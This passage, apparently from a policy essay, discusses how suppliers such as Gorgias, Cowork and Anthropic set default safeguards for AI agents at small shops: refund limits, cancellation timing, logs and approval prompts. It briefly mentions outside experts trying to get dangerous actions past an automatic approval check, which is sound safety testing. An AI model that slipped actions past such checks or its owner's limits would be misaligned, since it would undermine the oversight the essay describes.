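| Many customers use the same trick over a weekend | No default limit on the day's total | How much the shop can afford to lose in a day |
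| The agent misstates the returns policy | Pass the question to staff if the agent can't answer confidently | Whether the policy on the website is correct |

A shop can set conditions on a Gorgias action based on the customer's profile, the order and what the customer has entered, but not on a running total of what the agent has given away that day. Other suppliers do offer a daily limit. Karri, a co-founder of the help-desk company Commslayer, announced a refund action with a maximum percentage, a maximum amount per refund, a daily limit and an option to pay in store credit. Of these controls, the daily limit would have contained the weekend of fraudulent claims.

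Some gaps come from how a shop's own systems connect. Gorgias' *AI Agent Actions* warns that cancelling an order in Shopify does not cancel it in a separate shipping app. Suppose a customer orders an €80 tent at 9:00 and the shipping app copies the order at 9:30. If the customer asks to cancel at 10:00 and the agent refunds the full amount, the warehouse could still send the tent that afternoon. Gorgias suggests allowing cancellations only for recent orders and gives "less than 2 hours ago" as an example. That limit would be too long for this shop, and only somebody who knows when the warehouse collects its orders could set the right one.

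Gorgias lets owners try the agent in practice conversations, but the actions use real data from the connected apps, so a test cancellation can cancel a real order. Gorgias advises using a test customer profile, but an owner who hasn't read that advice might not learn of the risk until a customer complains.

Gorgias and Cowork both provide logs, but the shop would get more use out of Gorgias's. Gorgias tags every conversation its agent has handled and shows why the agent responded as it did, so the bookkeeper could read a few every Friday. Cowork lets Team owners send a record of its actions to monitoring software, which a twelve-person shop is unlikely to have. When Cowork runs on an employee's own computer, the history stays there, and the owner of a Team account can't manage it centrally. If the marketing employee uses a personal subscription, the owner has no control over the settings.

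### Objections to relying on suppliers

One objection is that suppliers know too little about the firms they serve. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, accepts that developers are best placed to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, but argues that the organisation that bears the consequences should decide on particular actions. In one of Wang's examples, an agent changes a live business system, and the supplier sees the command but only the company knows whether the change would interrupt its sales. Similarly, Gorgias can't tell whether a camper who has reported three broken tent poles is telling the truth.

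Wang proposes that suppliers provide a minimum set of standard safeguards and deployers decide the rest. The standard safeguards can cover a lot for a small firm, because a supplier can hold refunds until a person approves them without knowing anything about the firm. The supplier can also ask for information it lacks. Anthropic's *How to install and use the Claude for Small Business plugin* describes a set-up conversation in which Claude asks what the firm does and who works there, then adjusts defaults written for a typical small business. Help desk software could similarly keep refunds off until the owner enters a maximum.

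Wang's argument for giving deployers the final say suits large companies better than shops, because Wang's examples are of deployers with reviewers, approval chains and audit duties. Wang also works for a company and recommends a system for recording approvals that builds on an earlier proposal for one. The owner of the camping shop has the final say in principle, but if the owner never opens the settings, whoever chose the default decides in practice.

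Suppliers also have commercial reasons to reduce friction, as makers of consent pop-ups did when they left out the "reject all" button. Gorgias bills shops for the conversations its agent automates, so it may earn less when the agent hands more of them to staff. Microsoft turned on two-step login for new business customers only after five years of disappointing uptake, although it was already managing security settings for its private users. According to Practical 365's *Talking Secure Systems at TEC 2022*, Weinert told the conference that business accounts were 50 times more likely to be compromised than private ones, though criminals probably also try harder to break into businesses.

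Fewer approval prompts could be safer, because people who have to approve everything soon stop reading, and an automatic check might catch more than a tired owner would. Before release, Anthropic had outside security experts try to get dangerous actions past its automatic check. Yet it advises customers to watch closely, or consider going back to manual approval, when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. Small firms would want agents mostly for tasks like these. A strict default for those three, with automatic approval for everything else, would follow Anthropic's advice and still avoid most of the prompts.

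Bad publicity can push suppliers to add controls. Replit separated its test databases from live ones after Jason Lemkin complained publicly. But a supplier is unlikely to face a public outcry over shops that lose €80 at a time, especially if the owners haven't noticed the losses.

A third complaint is that suppliers use contracts and documentation to shift responsibility to the customer. Anthropic tells owners that the important decisions are theirs and that no approval mode replaces their judgment. Owners can fairly be held responsible for what they charge for a tent, but less so for a setting they have never seen. The law limits the practice in some cases. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and are due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A customer poisoned by a gas stove after bad advice from an agent might then have a claim against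 the software's maker, regardless of the maker's contract with the shop. The rules don't cover a business's own financial losses, so the shop couldn't use them to recover mistaken refunds.

The last worry is the power of a few suppliers, who would set the rules for millions of firms. One bad default would affect all of those firms at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Wang adds that companies produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, while the average score on an index of developers' openness fell from 58 to 40.

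A default that the owner can change gives the supplier less power than a fixed rule does, so QuickBooks' missing switches are more worrying than Microsoft's two-step login, which customers could refuse at first. Microsoft has since made the login mandatory for all users of its Azure cloud. A mandatory login is easier to defend than a mandatory refund policy would be. The freedom to change supplier also means little unless owners can take their records and instructions with them.

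### Duties for suppliers

Wang compares official guidance from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada and finds that most of it places much of the responsibility on the organisation using the AI. The EU goes furthest in placing duties on suppliers. Making the user responsible makes sense for a bank, but a twelve-person shop is the party least able to do the work.

Cloud computing offers a possible model. Under its "shared responsibility" arrangement, the supplier secures the data centres and underlying software, while the customer looks after its own data, accounts and settings. Customers often get the settings wrong, so the suppliers' defaults matter a great deal. For agents, the platform could handle whatever is the same for every customer: keeping payments, deletions and outgoing messages off until somebody turns them on, requiring a limit for each payment and each day,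 keeping a log that a bookkeeper can read, and providing a working off switch. A shop using an agent would choose the amounts, keep its returns policy correct and name somebody to handle the cases the agent passes on.

A law could require platforms to set safe defaults. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require makers of software and connected devices to ship them with secure default settings from December 2027. But it largely leaves out services that run entirely online, as many help desks do, and it covers security against attackers, so it wouldn't require a limit on the refunds an agent can give. Under a broader law, someone would also have to decide which defaults are safe enough. Small platforms would complain about the cost, with some justification, because a start-up selling a help desk to 200 shops may, like its customers, have no compliance staff.

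In 2026, a few of the largest AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments apply to those companies and not to deployers, so a developer could keep all of them even if a small shop's agent refunded the same order twice.
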